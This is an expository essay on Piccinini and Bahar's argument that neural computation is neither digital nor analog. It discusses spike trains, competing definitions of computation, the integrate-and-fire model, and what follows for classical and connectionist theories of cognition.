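# Piccinini and Bahar on neural computation as neither digital nor analog

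## What the paper asks, and what it means by computation

Computationalism is the view that the brain is a computing system and that its computations explain cognition. It has been the mainstream theory of cognition for over half a century, though its supporters have never agreed on which type of computation it involves. In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, Piccinini and Bahar (2013) ask whether brains compute and, if so, how. They conclude that brains do compute, and that neural computation is *sui generis*, a kind of its own, distinct from the digital and analog computation familiar from engineering.

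Gualtiero Piccinini is a philosopher at the University of Missouri, and much of his work concerns what makes a physical system a computer. Sonya Bahar is a biophysicist who does theoretical and experimental neuroscience.

Their argument depends on the signals that neurons (nerve cells) send one another. A neuron collects input from other cells, and when that input reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike (or action potential), a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre and usually releases chemicals called neurotransmitters onto the next cells. Input below the threshold produces no spike, and stronger input above it doesn't produce a bigger one, which is why physiologists speak of an all-or-none law. Stronger input can, however, change the pattern of spikes. The sequence of spikes that a neuron emits over time is its spike train. The firing rate is the number of spikes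 per unit of time, and spike timing is when the spikes occur, relative to one another or to an event such as a flash of light. Ten spikes spread evenly over a second and ten packed into the first tenth of that second have the same rate for the second but very different timing.

### Logic gates, analog machines and a muddle about words

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and his collaborator Walter Pitts based a theory of the mind on the all-or-none law, which says that a neuron either fires or does not, much as a proposition is either true or false. They argued that a neuron is therefore equivalent to a logic gate, a device that takes a few binary digits and outputs one. A cell with two inputs computes AND if it needs both to reach threshold, and OR if either is enough. A large enough network of these cells performs the logical operations of a digital computer, and McCulloch and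 Pitts held that such operations explain cognition. As Piccinini recounts in *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, John von Neumann then borrowed their notation for his 1945 computer design, so brain theory and computer engineering influenced each other.

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini lists others who likened the brain to an analog computer, including Kenneth Craik, who wrote in the same year as McCulloch and Pitts, and later Ralph Gerard and Karl Lashley. Alan Turing, whose mathematics of computation McCulloch and Pitts had built on, wrote in 1950 that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". He compared it with the differential analyser, a machine that solved systems of equations by integrating continuous functions, but did not quite call the brain an analog computer.

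The two comparisons met head-on in March 1950, at the seventh of the ten Macy conferences on cybernetics. Gerard argued there that neural computation is more analog than digital, and McCulloch, Pitts, von Neumann and Norbert Wiener were among those who took up the question. The participants came to see that they were using the two words in at least three senses:

- For some, "digital" meant any variable that jumps between separate values, and "analog" any variable that changes smoothly.
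- For some, the words named types of machine: digital computers, which manipulate strings of discrete states, and analog computers, which mainly integrate continuous signals.
- For some, the words named codes. A digital code uses numerals; an analog code uses a quantity that rises and falls with the thing it represents.

A nervous system can be digital in one of these senses and analog in another. For example, a spike is all-or-none, but a firing rate that rises with the brightness of a light is an analog code. Pitts remarked that digital and analog devices "are not logical opposites" and that there is a third option between them. Piccinini presents his own view as an echo of that remark. The precedent is weak, because Pitts didn't describe the third option in the exchange Piccinini quotes.

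### Generic, digital and analog computation

Piccinini and Bahar's use of "analog" and "digital" is closest to the one that names types of machine. For them, analog computation requires continuous signals, and digital computation requires strings of digits. Both are kinds of computation in the generic sense, a broader notion that Piccinini developed with the philosopher Andrea Scarantino.

Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation vs. Information Processing*, count a process as generic computation when it has the function of manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule that applies to those vehicles. A vehicle is the physical state or signal on which the process operates. It is medium-independent when its processing depends only on how its parts differ along some relevant dimension, whatever it is made of. A rule is a mapping from inputs, and internal states where they matter,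 to outputs, and it need not be written down. The function requirement excludes cases like a rock warming in the morning sun. One could label the rock's successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, and a very permissive account would count this as computation, but alternating between 0 and 1 is not the rock's function.

Digital computation is the processing of strings of digits by rules. A digit is a discrete state of one of finitely many types that the system can reliably tell apart, and the digits in a string must have a clear order from first to last. A digit need not stand for a number. Piccinini (2016), in *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, gives a slightly more exact definition, in which each digital system has a finite alphabet of digits and a fixed rule *f* that determines, for every input string *s* (and internal state, if relevant), whether there is an output string *f*(*s*) and which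 string it is. Where the rule defines no output, the mechanism should produce none. An abacus is an everyday example. Each bead is up or down, the columns have an order, and a bead stuck halfway is a fault, not an extra value. McCulloch also used the abacus as an example of a digital device in *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, where he called the nervous system a logical machine "par excellence".

Analog computation is the processing of continuous signals, which can take any real value within some interval. The standard example is the analog computer, whose function is to solve certain systems of differential equations. Its key part is the integrator. In a mechanical integrator, a ball rests on a disc that spins at constant speed. The farther the ball is from the centre, the faster it turns, so if its distance from the centre at each moment is *x*(*t*), its total rotation is proportional to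 the integral of *x* over time. If that total, with its sign reversed, is fed back to set the ball's position, the machine traces out a solution of d*y*/d*t* = −*ky*. A simpler device is the slide rule, which multiplies two numbers by adding lengths, since log *ab* = log *a* + log *b*. It doesn't solve differential equations, but it operates on a continuous quantity, and any position of the slide is valid.

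An analog computer always has some margin of measurement error, so it cannot reliably distinguish every pair of values its variables can take. Digits must be reliably distinguishable, so continuous signals are not just digits with very many values. Analog computation still counts as generic computation because it depends only on how the variables change, not on what the device is made of. An integrator, for example, can be a ball on a disc or an electronic amplifier.

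Not everyone ties "analog" to continuity: Corey Maley, in *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), calls that received view "simply wrong".

### Why representation is left out

None of these definitions includes representation, and that omission is contentious. Rival accounts hold that to compute is to process things that stand for other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* sums up these accounts with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan, "no computation without representation". Piccinini and Scarantino reply that one can define computations over strings of digits whether they mean something, like "avocado", or nothing, like "2#r %h@". Their *Computation and information* adds the case of a computer that alphabetizes a list of meaningless words. The sorting works as usual because the rule depends only on the letters and their positions.

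The example shows that the sorting does not depend on meaning, but it leaves open whether brains use representations. Piccinini and Scarantino accept that most computations operate on representations.

A non-semantic account of computation lets one classify a neural signal by its form without first settling what it represents. Piccinini told readers of an early draft that this was why he had made such a "big fuss" over having one. Some philosophers call a computer analog when its internal states resemble what they represent. Glenn Carruthers, one of the draft's readers, pointed out that someone who already thinks the brain is analog in that older sense has no reason to care about an argument that it is not analog in Piccinini's sense. Piccinini answered that he had no quarrel with the claim that brains process "analog models". So the paper's denial that neural computation is analog does not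 extend to the older sense.

### The claim that brains compute

Piccinini posted that draft for comment before submission, under the title *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*. Its abstract opened with the thesis that neural processes are neither analog nor digital computations but a third kind. The journal *Cognitive Science* put the finished paper online late in 2012, going by Piccinini's announcement that November, and published it in January 2013. That thesis comes later in the published abstract. Piccinini and Bahar first separate computationalism from theses that people confuse with it, then distinguish the kinds of computation, and then defend what they call a weak version of computationalism, that neural processes are computations in the generic sense. After that, they reject the digital and analog options "on empirical grounds".

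The addition fills a gap, because showing that a process is neither digital nor analog computation does not show that it is a third kind of computation. Digestion, for example, is neither, but it isn't computation. A smaller change is that the published version uses the spike train as its example of a neural signal, where the draft used the spike rate. The spike train better suits an argument about discrete elements because it consists of spikes, while a rate is a number calculated from them.

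The main argument for the weak thesis is the argument from medium independence, which runs as follows:

1. A process is a generic computation if its rules are sensitive only to differences between parts of its vehicles along certain dimensions, and "insensitive to any more concrete physical properties of the vehicles".
2. The vehicles of neural processes are spike trains, and the features of spike trains that make a functional difference are chiefly rate and timing.
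3. Rate and timing do not belong to neural tissue in particular. A silicon circuit could carry them.
4. So neural processes are generic computations.

Piccinini's later work gives an example of such a rule, rectified linear summation, which adds up the weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ* and weights *w*₁ to *wₙ*, the output is max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ*). Even when the *x*'s are firing rates, the formula has no term for sodium ions or membranes.

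Medium independence is a stronger property than multiple realisability, though the two are easily confused. A thing is multiply realisable if it can be built in more than one way. Corkscrews are multiply realisable, since some have a screw and a lever and others a pair of prongs. But a corkscrew is defined by a specific physical effect, getting a cork out of a bottle, so a device that did something abstractly similar to voltages would not be a corkscrew. Digestion is likewise defined by particular chemical changes in particular substances. The definition of a medium-independent process includes no such effect. If neural processes were like corkscrews, one could perhaps build them from unusual materials, but they still would not be computations.

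The argument depends mainly on its second and third steps. To support them, Piccinini and Bahar observe that the relevant features of spike trains are similar across the nervous system, whether the stimulus is a sound, a sight or a touch. This is true and important, but it is evidence that the signal does not depend on the physical character of the *stimulus*. The spikes for sound and light still occur in the same medium, neural tissue. The further claim that silicon could do the same job holds only if the rate and timing of spikes are all that matter.

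Critics have challenged that condition. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) objects that nobody has yet shown that neurotransmitters are not vehicles of neural computation. If some of them are, then some operations of the brain are not computations, or the brain does not literally compute as existing mathematical theories describe, or not all computation is medium-independent. Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, goes further, holding that signalling in the brain, including spiking, is mostly medium-dependent. Piccinini counts neurotransmitters, along with voltages and ions, as part of the medium, and takes the functional principles to be largely independent of them. Who is right depends on what neurotransmitters do. If a neurotransmitter matters only because it raises or lowers firing by some amount for some time,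 a circuit could copy that effect without chemistry. But if its molecular properties matter in ways that no such summary captures, the third step fails for the processes concerned.

Maley objects to the criterion itself, arguing that on one reading of "medium-independent" too many things compute, and on the other neural processes don't qualify. The second result is more awkward for Piccinini and Bahar, because they mean their case for generic computation in brains to be a finding, not a stipulation.

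Piccinini and Bahar's second argument is based on information. The nervous system controls the body by feedback, responding to stimuli from the body and the surroundings, including the effects of its own earlier activity. Sufficiently complex control, they say, requires internal variables that correlate reliably with external ones, and the system must process those variables on the basis of the information they carry. Since any medium can carry information, they conclude that processing it is generic computation. Wajnerman Paz (2013), in *Modal Considerations on Information Processing and Computation in the Nervous System*, disputes this last step. A predator can learn that prey is near from a scent or from a pattern of light, though the two have no structure in common. They carry the same information because of their relation to the prey, and this doesn't limit which of their physical properties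 the predator's nervous system exploits. A system could therefore process information by rules that depend on concrete physical detail. The objection looks sound, so the case for generic computation has to rest on the argument from rate and timing.

In response to the draft, Carruthers asked whether the vehicles were the spikes of single neurons or patterns of firing across networks. Piccinini replied that he meant the patterns, which are made up of individual spikes.

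### Fodor's refusal of the word

Fodor drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. According to Piccinini, he agreed that neural processes appear to be nondigital, but took this to mean that they are not computational. "What is usually characterized as computational neurology isn't computational", he wrote to Piccinini in 2005.

This disagreement is partly about the word "computation". Fodor reserved it for digital computation, while Piccinini and Bahar use it for generic computation. They would accept his sentence if "digital computation" replaced "computation". Their usage is better, since engineers built analog computers well before modern digital ones, and neuroscientists now routinely call the processing of spike trains computation. But the choice of word makes no difference to how the brain works.

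The rest of the disagreement would remain even if both sides defined computation the same way. Whether neural processes follow rules that another medium could implement is a question about neurons, which Fodor's remark does not address. The two sides also disagree about what explains thinking. Fodor believed that thought is digital computation over language-like symbols, so he took nondigital neurons as a reason to look for a computational theory of mind outside neurology, not as evidence against such a theory. Piccinini and Bahar think that theories of cognition should be recast in terms of what neurons do. Both sides agree that spike trains are not strings of digits, but this is an empirical claim, and McCulloch and Pitts denied it after considering the same all-or-none spikes.

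## Why spike trains are neither strings of digits nor continuous signals

McCulloch and Pitts could treat spikes as binary digits because their model included something that real neurons seem to lack. In the model, time advances in equal steps that are the same for every cell, and at each step a cell either fires or doesn't. Without those shared steps, the all-or-none law no longer gives a string of 0s and 1s. The abstract of *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* contains the whole argument in brief, and it can be set out like this:

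1. Digital computation requires strings of digits.
2. Analog computation requires continuous signals.
3. Typical neural signals, such as spike trains, are graded: they vary by degrees, as continuous signals do.
4. But they consist of discrete functional elements, namely spikes.
5. So typical neural signals are neither strings of digits nor continuous signals.
6. So neural computation is neither digital nor analog. It is *sui generis*.

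The conclusion depends on definitions of what digital and analog computation require, and on the empirical claims that spike trains are graded and that they consist of discrete functional elements. It covers only typical neural signals, so one atypical neuron would not refute it. Piccinini (2021), in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, allows that some neural computations may be digital or nearly so, and calls this an interesting empirical question.

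### Spikes and digits

A spike differs from silence about as sharply as a 1 differs from a 0. But a string of spikes alone has only one type of digit, so it can vary only in length. To get a second type, one has to count silence as a digit, and the number of 0s in twelve milliseconds of silence depends on how long a 0 lasts. Digital computers settle this by operating on their digits during intervals of precisely defined duration, as Colombo and Piccinini explain in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023). According to Piccinini, spikes do not occur within well-defined intervals of this kind.

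Suppose a neuron fires at 4, 9, 21 and 26 milliseconds. Dividing time into 5-millisecond bins from 0, and writing 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without, gives 110011. If the bins start at 2 milliseconds instead, the same spikes give 110110. With 10-millisecond bins starting at 0, the spike counts are 2, 0, 2, which isn't binary. Nothing about the spikes makes one of these readings more correct than the others. In a computer, the clock fixes the reading, because the components read their inputs on its ticks and a pulse that arrives slightly early still counts as the same digit in the same place.

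Digital computation does not strictly require a clock. An abacus has none, and some computer chips use extra signals instead of a central clock to mark when each digit is ready. So the absence of a clock in the brain would not show that spike trains are not strings of digits if something else did the same job.

One possible reference point is the moment a stimulus appears, and experimenters commonly measure spike times from it. In *Reading spike timing without a clock*, Panzeri, Ince and colleagues (2014) note that timing measured this way carries a lot of sensory information, much of which is lost when spikes are added up over longer windows, but they say it is unclear whether downstream neurons can access that information. Unlike the experimenter, the brain has only its own activity to indicate when the stimulus appeared. The same problem affects *Refractoriness Accounts for Variable Spike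 Burst Responses in Somatosensory Cortex*, a study of the brain area that handles touch. The researchers gave each spike train a binary word, such as 111 or 101, according to whether the neuron fired in each of three windows. They placed the edges of the windows at dips in the response averaged over many trials, which is not available to an animal feeling a single touch.

A rhythm that the brain generates itself would be a better candidate, because sending and receiving cells could share it. *Cortical Neural Computation by Discrete Results Hypothesis* proposes that the cortex samples the continuous flow of sensory information in brief, separate periods. If so, each period could perhaps serve as a bin. But the receiving cells would also have to ignore when in the period a spike occurred, or sort its timing into a few fixed classes, and evidence of sampling alone wouldn't show that they do.

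One could also look for strings across neurons instead of over time, as when eight wires carry the eight bits of a byte at once. Something must then determine which spikes belong to the same string. If three neurons fire at 20, 22 and 27 milliseconds, do they form one string or two? Piccinini answers that spikes in different neurons are more or less synchronous, that the degree of synchrony seems to matter to how the system works, and that the spikes lack the exact alignment a digital code needs.

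The most important reason is that spike rate and timing, the features on which the case for generic computation relied, vary by degrees. The voltages in a digital chip do too, but the chip is built to ignore small differences, so that 4.8 volts and 5.1 volts both count as a 1. Spike trains therefore fail to be digital only if small differences in rate or timing affect what happens next. There is good evidence that they do in some systems. The University of St Andrews' research page *Neural coding* gives pitch coding in the auditory nerve as a clear case where precise spike timing matters. According to *Timing Precision in Population Coding of Natural Scenes*, some visual neurons repeat their responses to within a millisecond when a stimulus drives them strongly, but are less precise with stimuli that suit them less well. Such precision doesn't make a signal digital, since timing can be precise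 and still vary by degrees.

Piccinini also mentions randomness. Whether a neuron fires depends partly on chance events in its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane, so even a carefully controlled stimulus does not produce the same spikes each time. *Thermodynamic Formalism in Neuronal Dynamics and Spike Train Statistics* contrasts this variability with computer codes. Randomness alone is a weak reason to deny that spike trains are digital, since engineers send digits down noisy lines all the time. Piccinini makes the stronger claim that the randomness cannot be described as chance variation among well-defined digital states. That claim depends on the points about intervals and gradedness.

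### The search for exact spike patterns

If neurons repeatedly produced the same precise pattern of spikes, those patterns might serve as the symbols of a digital code. Several groups of neuroscientists reported such patterns in the 1980s and 1990s, but Piccinini cites one study as evidence that they were statistical artefacts.

Oram, Wiener and colleagues (1999), in *Stochastic Nature of Precisely Timed Spike Patterns in Visual System Neuronal Responses*, recorded from an awake rhesus monkey that stared at a fixed point while pictures appeared for 300 milliseconds each. They used 32 neurons from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, and 19 from the primary visual cortex. They timed spikes to the millisecond and looked for triplets, which are three spikes separated by two particular intervals. Each interval could be up to 25 milliseconds long, so there were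 25 × 25 = 625 possible types. A triplet counted as repeating if its type occurred at least twice in one response.

Repeating triplets were common, involving at least 60% of the spikes in excitatory responses. The researchers then measured how much information the responses carried about which picture the monkey was looking at. In the relay neurons, the number of spikes carried 0.36 bits on average and the number of repeating triplets carried 0.14. In the cortex, the figures were 0.41 and 0.15. Using both numbers together still gave 0.36 and 0.41, so the triplets added no information beyond the spike count.

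Oram and colleagues could account for the number of repeating triplets without a special timing mechanism. Earlier statistical models had predicted fewer triplets, which seemed to point to such a mechanism, but two of the standard models assumed that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. In these data the variance was 1.44 times the mean in the relay neurons and 2.90 times in the cortex, so responses with unusually many spikes were more common than the models allowed. Such responses contain a disproportionate number of triplets, because the number of ways to pick three spikes grows much faster than the number of spikes. Oram and colleagues built a new model that placed spikes at random but kept each trial's actual spike count, the rise and fall of the firing rate, and the distribution of the shortest gaps between spikes. It predicted the number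 of repeating triplets almost exactly. When they tested the 625 triplet types individually at the 5% level, about 31 should have been significant by chance, and the average number that were significant was indistinguishable from that.

This is good evidence against one candidate for a digital code, but it is narrower than Piccinini's summary suggests. It covers single neurons in two visual areas responding to still pictures, and Oram and colleagues say they had not tested their model on bursting or rhythmic neurons. They describe the patterns as consistent with chance. They also accept earlier evidence that spike timing carries information at a resolution of about 20 milliseconds. Oram, Xiao and colleagues (2002) later reviewed recordings from visual and motor systems in *The temporal resolution of neural codes* and found the evidence inconclusive on whether more precise timing, at 1 to 10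 milliseconds, plays a role.

### Spikes and continuous signals

Piccinini and Scarantino had already remarked that spike trains don't look much like continuous variables, but they left open whether neural computation is digital, analog or something else. The 2013 argument rests on the claim that spikes are discrete *functional* elements. Discreteness alone isn't enough, because an electric current also consists of discrete things, electrons, and electronic analog computers are still analog. An integrator in such a computer responds to the total charge, and no single electron has a function of its own. A single spike does seem to have one, since it can be the input that takes the next cell over its threshold. For some neurons in the auditory cortex, the entire response to a tone is exactly one spike or none.

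All-or-none spikes can add up to a nearly graded quantity when they are averaged over many neurons. If a single neuron fires four spikes in 100 milliseconds, its rate is 40 per second, and a fifth spike raises it to 50. If the rate is averaged over 100 neurons for the same 100 milliseconds, one extra spike changes the mean by only 0.1 per second. The steps never disappear as more neurons are included, but they soon become too small to use as digits. If the 100 neurons fire independently at around 40 per second with Poisson variability, chance alone moves their mean rate by about 2 per second from one trial to the next, twenty times the size of a step.

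If other neurons respond only to such averages, the signal might as well be continuous, and the discreteness of spikes would matter about as little to neural computation as the discreteness of electrons does to an analog computer. Romain Brette's *Philosophy of the Spike* (2015) describes an unsettled dispute among neuroscientists over this. On the classical view, the firing rate is the basic unit of neural computation and the timing of individual spikes hardly matters, while a rival family of theories holds that computation depends on how spikes are coordinated in time. In *Rate vs. timing*, a series of posts, Brette accepts that neurons lose some information by turning graded signals into spikes, which lets them send signals a long way. But he thinks it is probably wrong, or at least incomplete, to treat spikes as mere stand-ins for a continuous signal. For instance, neurons fire before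 they have any synapses, and normal development depends on this firing. That shows that spikes do more than stand in for a rate, but not that individual spikes matter to computation in the adult brain. Premise 4 is therefore best supported where timing matters, as in the auditory nerve, and least supported where only pooled rates matter.

The argument from spike trains does not cover all neurons. Most cells in the retina do not spike but signal by graded potentials, smooth changes in the voltage across their membranes, which are continuous signals in the ordinary sense. Piccinini acknowledges graded potentials and counts them as further evidence against digital coding, but they are not evidence against the analog view.

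Spikes also vary more in duration, height and shape than the all-or-none law suggests. In some neurons, the cell's voltage just before it fires changes the width of the spike, which changes how much neurotransmitter the cell releases. Neuroscientists usually treat spikes as identical, which is harmless for many purposes. Where a spike's shape carries information, though, the signal combines discrete events with continuous variation within them. This makes it even less like a string of digits, but closer to an analog signal than premise 4 implies.

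### Maley's definition of analog

The second half of the argument fails if analog computation does not require continuity. On Maley's account, analog computation manipulates analog representations. A representation is analog when a physical magnitude represents something by varying along with it, whether smoothly or in steps. The pile of sand in an hourglass, for example, represents the time that has passed by growing with it, even though it grows grain by grain. A numeral works differently, since the mark "9" is not nine times bigger than the mark "1". By Maley's standard, a firing rate that tracks brightness is analog even though the spikes are separate.

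Maley's definition has advantages. It sorts signals by how they represent, which is often what neuroscientists want to know. It also groups signals that Piccinini and Bahar's definitions separate, and does so without adding a new category. For example, information about brightness passes through the retina as graded potentials and leaves the eye as spikes. On Piccinini and Bahar's definitions, the signal is continuous at the first stage and neither continuous nor a string of digits at the second. On Maley's, it can be analog at both stages, because some magnitude varies with the brightness at each. Maley concludes that brains may well be analog computers.

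Piccinini largely accepts this. In the 2021 post he says that he and Maley differ on some details but that, given Maley's definition, he agrees with the main conclusion. He denies that neural computation is analog "in an important technical sense", the one that requires continuous signals. So he and Maley do not disagree about any fact concerning spikes. The claim that there is a third kind of computation holds only if analog computation means processing continuous signals, and someone who prefers Maley's definition has been given no reason to accept that claim. The choice between the definitions isn't arbitrary, however. Piccinini and Bahar's definition concerns the sort of components a system needs, and integrating smooth voltages requires a different device from collecting pulses. Maley's definition also leaves out any neural code in which nothing varies with the thing represented, such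 as one that identifies an object by the order in which several cells fire.

Carruthers also objected that the 2011 draft of *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, by defining computation as processing "according to rules", excluded from the start any computer whose states resemble what they represent. Piccinini replied that he used "rule" more broadly than the defenders of such computers did, so his argument covered their computers too, or at least the aspects of them that have nothing to do with meaning. This reply is fair, because a neural state could resemble what it represents and still consist of spike trains. Resemblance is therefore compatible with the claim that neural computation is *sui generis*.

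### The hybrid view

Another way to avoid positing a third kind of computation is to say that brains are partly digital and partly analog. John von Neumann, in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), described nervous processes as changing from digital to analog and back. The idea persists in *Primary cilia and neural computation*, which describes neurons as combining analog inputs, turning the result into discrete outputs with a threshold, and sending those outputs on.

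The hybrid view's description of what a neuron does is hard to fault, and Piccinini's own account is nearly the same. The dispute is over whether the discrete part counts as "digital". An analog-to-digital converter measures a voltage at set times and outputs a numeral for each measurement. A neuron fires a spike whenever its voltage reaches threshold, and the time of the spike can itself be part of the signal. The brain is a hybrid if "digital" just means discontinuous, but not if it means computing with strings of digits, because spike trains aren't such strings for the reasons already given.

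### A positive account

Navneet Chopra, a reader of the 2021 post, complained that "neither digital nor analog" doesn't say what neural processes *are*. Piccinini answered that they are transformations of neural signals by rules sensitive to rate and timing, and that mathematical theories already describe them in detail.

One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats a neuron as a container that fills with charge and leaks:

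τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*_rest) + *R*·*I*(*t*)

Here *V* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *V*_rest is the value it returns to without incoming current, *I*(*t*) is the incoming current and *R* is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. Under a rule separate from the equation, the model emits a spike and resets *V* to a lower value when *V* reaches a threshold.

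A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron might realistically have a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds, a resting and reset voltage of −70 millivolts, and a threshold of −55 millivolts. A steady input with *R*·*I* = 14 millivolts raises the voltage to −56 millivolts, where it levels off, so the neuron never fires. With 20 millivolts it fires every 13.9 milliseconds, or 72 times a second. With 30 millivolts it fires every 6.9 milliseconds, or 144 times a second. As Piccinini and Bahar describe, the output consists of discrete events whose rate varies by degrees with the input.

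The model can also describe how a receiving cell might respond to the four spikes at 4, 9, 21 and 26 milliseconds. Suppose each spike gives the cell's voltage the same small push, which fades with time, and the cell stays below threshold. At 30 milliseconds, the four pushes together amount to 1.27 times a single fresh push. If the last spike comes at 27 milliseconds instead of 26, the total is 1.34. Dividing the time into 5-millisecond bins starting at 0 gives 110011 in both cases, but the cell has no bins and weights each spike by how recent it is.

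Neuroscientists use the model widely. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025), for example, describes a simulated visual cortex with 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory cells of this type, chosen because they model how neurons sum inputs over time and fire at a threshold. They omit much else, including the shape of the spike.

The model gives some support to Piccinini and Bahar's further claim that neural computation needs a mathematical theory of its own. The standard theory of digital computation covers functions from strings to strings, and it does not account for a spike that comes a millisecond late. The differential equation would suit an analog computer, but the threshold rule is a conditional instruction, and *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* points out that such instructions require jumps that break continuity. So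 neither the digital nor the analog theory, as it stands, naturally fits even this very simple neuron.

But the mathematics isn't new. The integrate-and-fire equation is a first-order differential equation with a reset, and a digital computer can simulate it to any desired accuracy. Joshua Stern, another reader of the 2011 draft, predicted for this sort of reason that any workable *sui generis* theory would reduce to Turing's kind of computation. Piccinini replied that the thesis is about which type of computation natural cognition uses. The reply is sound as far as it goes, because simulating a neuron digitally doesn't make the neuron digital, any more than simulating the weather makes the weather digital. Still, the need shown so far is only for equations that fit neurons. A theory comparable to Turing's would also have to specify which functions networks of spiking cells can and cannot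 compute, and the integrate-and-fire equation doesn't do that, since it describes one cell at a time.

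## What follows for classical and connectionist theories of cognition

In the abstract of *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, Piccinini and Bahar conclude that theories of cognition that rely on non-neural notions of computation "ought to be ...". Replacing such a theory means giving it up for one about what neurons do, while reinterpreting it means keeping it as a rough description of a process that works differently underneath.

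Piccinini and Bahar write that several popular views about neural computation are incorrect, though the abstract doesn't list them. In a later post, *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini rejects two assumptions that were mainstream when he was a graduate student in the 1990s. One is that everything properly called computation is digital, and the other is that cognitive scientists must choose between classical and connectionist digital computation.

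### Fodor's language of thought

The best-known classical theory is the language of thought, which Fodor defended in *The Language of Thought* (1975). On this theory, to think that John loves Mary is to have in one's head a sentence of an inner language, Mentalese, made up of the symbols JOHN, LOVES and MARY. The sentence's meaning depends on what the symbols mean and how they are combined. Thinking is digital computation over such sentences, and each step depends only on their structure. A machine can derive "P" from "P and Q" using structure alone, and this step never leads from a truth to a falsehood. The theory thus explains how a mechanical process could reason well.

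"Language of thought" can mean much less than this. Piccinini distinguishes six versions, which require different things of the brain:

| Version | What the brain must contain |
|---|---|
| Representational | Some representations with a language-like structure |
| Computational | Those, plus some means of computing over them |
| Nonclassical | The same, with nondigital representations and computations |
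| Weak Classical | Digital symbols and some digital system that processes them |
| Moderate Classical | Those, plus digital memory separate from the processors |
| Strong Classical | Those, plus stored programs that control the processors |

Piccinini counts Fodor's 1975 book as Strong Classical, but many classicists claim less. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the computational theory of mind points out, most Turing machines (Alan Turing's abstract digital computers with unlimited memory) are not programmable, and classicists don't usually claim that the mind is. An argument against stored programs in the brain therefore does not affect most classicists' views.

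### Productivity and systematicity

The classicists' best evidence comes from what people can think. Thought is *productive*, in that only memory and lifespan limit how many different thoughts a person could have. It is also *systematic*, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

A language of thought explains both how a thinker can have so many thoughts and why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs like LOVES, a thinker has 1,100 symbols but can form 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million simple sentences, and symbols like AND allow indefinitely many more. Swapping JOHN and MARY turns one thought into the other. If each thought were a separate unstructured state, the thinker would need 100 million states for the simple sentences, and it would be a coincidence that the ability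 to think one of the thoughts about John and Mary always comes with the ability to think the other.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionist networks can't explain productivity and systematicity unless they implement a classical system. Piccinini replies that even if one nonclassical architecture fails to explain some ability, another might succeed. He mentions a well-known case from 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that two-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. But a network with a middle layer can, if one middle unit fires when at least one input is on, another fires only when both are, and the output unit fires when the first is active and the second is not.

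This shows that the classicist argument isn't a proof. A classicist can still offer it as an inference to the best explanation, and the possibility of a rival explanation doesn't defeat an existing one. Piccinini therefore needs actual rivals, and he cites several recent studies as evidence that nonclassical networks can be systematic enough. Other critics argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic thought is. If Piccinini or these critics are right, every theory of cognition has to explain systematicity, but systematicity doesn't favor digital symbols.

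### The level between algorithm and hardware

Fodor and Pylyshyn also defended classical theories by arguing that psychologists discover which symbols and algorithms the mind uses, while theories of neural networks can at best describe how the brain implements them. On this view, whether neurons are digital would matter no more to psychology than whether a computer uses vacuum tubes or microchips.

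Piccinini replies that this leaves out a level between the algorithm and the hardware, the computational architecture. When a computer multiplies two numbers, the computation is multiplication, the algorithm might be to work out partial products and add them up, and the hardware is a microchip. The architecture is the processors and memory that let the hardware carry out the algorithm. One can build the same architecture from vacuum tubes, relays or integrated circuits, but not from just anything. If no parts of a system work as logic gates, it isn't a conventional digital computer and can't run that computer's algorithms. Neuroscience therefore bears on psychology, because only the study of brains can show which architecture they have.

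The neuroscientist David Marr made the three-level scheme of computation, algorithm and implementation famous in 1982. His 1976 version, written with Tomaso Poggio, had a fourth level called "mechanisms". Poggio told Piccinini that Marr dropped it partly to keep things simple.

### Could nondigital neurons run a digital machine?

Piccinini's reply would settle the matter if each system had only one architecture, but one architecture can implement another. Two anonymous readers of his paper made almost the same objection on this ground. They said that even if neurons are messy and graded, large populations of them might jointly behave like a digital machine, much as a program can make one computer behave like another.

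Graded parts can in principle make up a digital whole. In 2020 Papadimitriou and colleagues published the assembly calculus, an idealised model of spiking neurons that form assemblies, groups that fire together. They showed that operations on assemblies could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. An assembly can work as a digit, even though none of its neurons does, if small differences in how many of them fire don't affect the cells that receive its signals. For example, those cells might respond in exactly the same way whether 85 or 95 of an assembly's 100 neurons fire, and not at all when only 20 do.

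Piccinini replies that a virtual machine is a body of data and instructions in a digital computer's memory, together with the execution of those instructions. Running one requires digital memory separate from the processors, addresses for finding items in that memory, and a way to track which item comes next. He finds no evidence that brains have any of these. A computer can store any string of digits at any address, whereas a typical population of neurons can store only the sort of information it specialises in. The same connections between neurons also process information, store it and change through learning, all at once. He concludes that the objection assumes the architecture in dispute.

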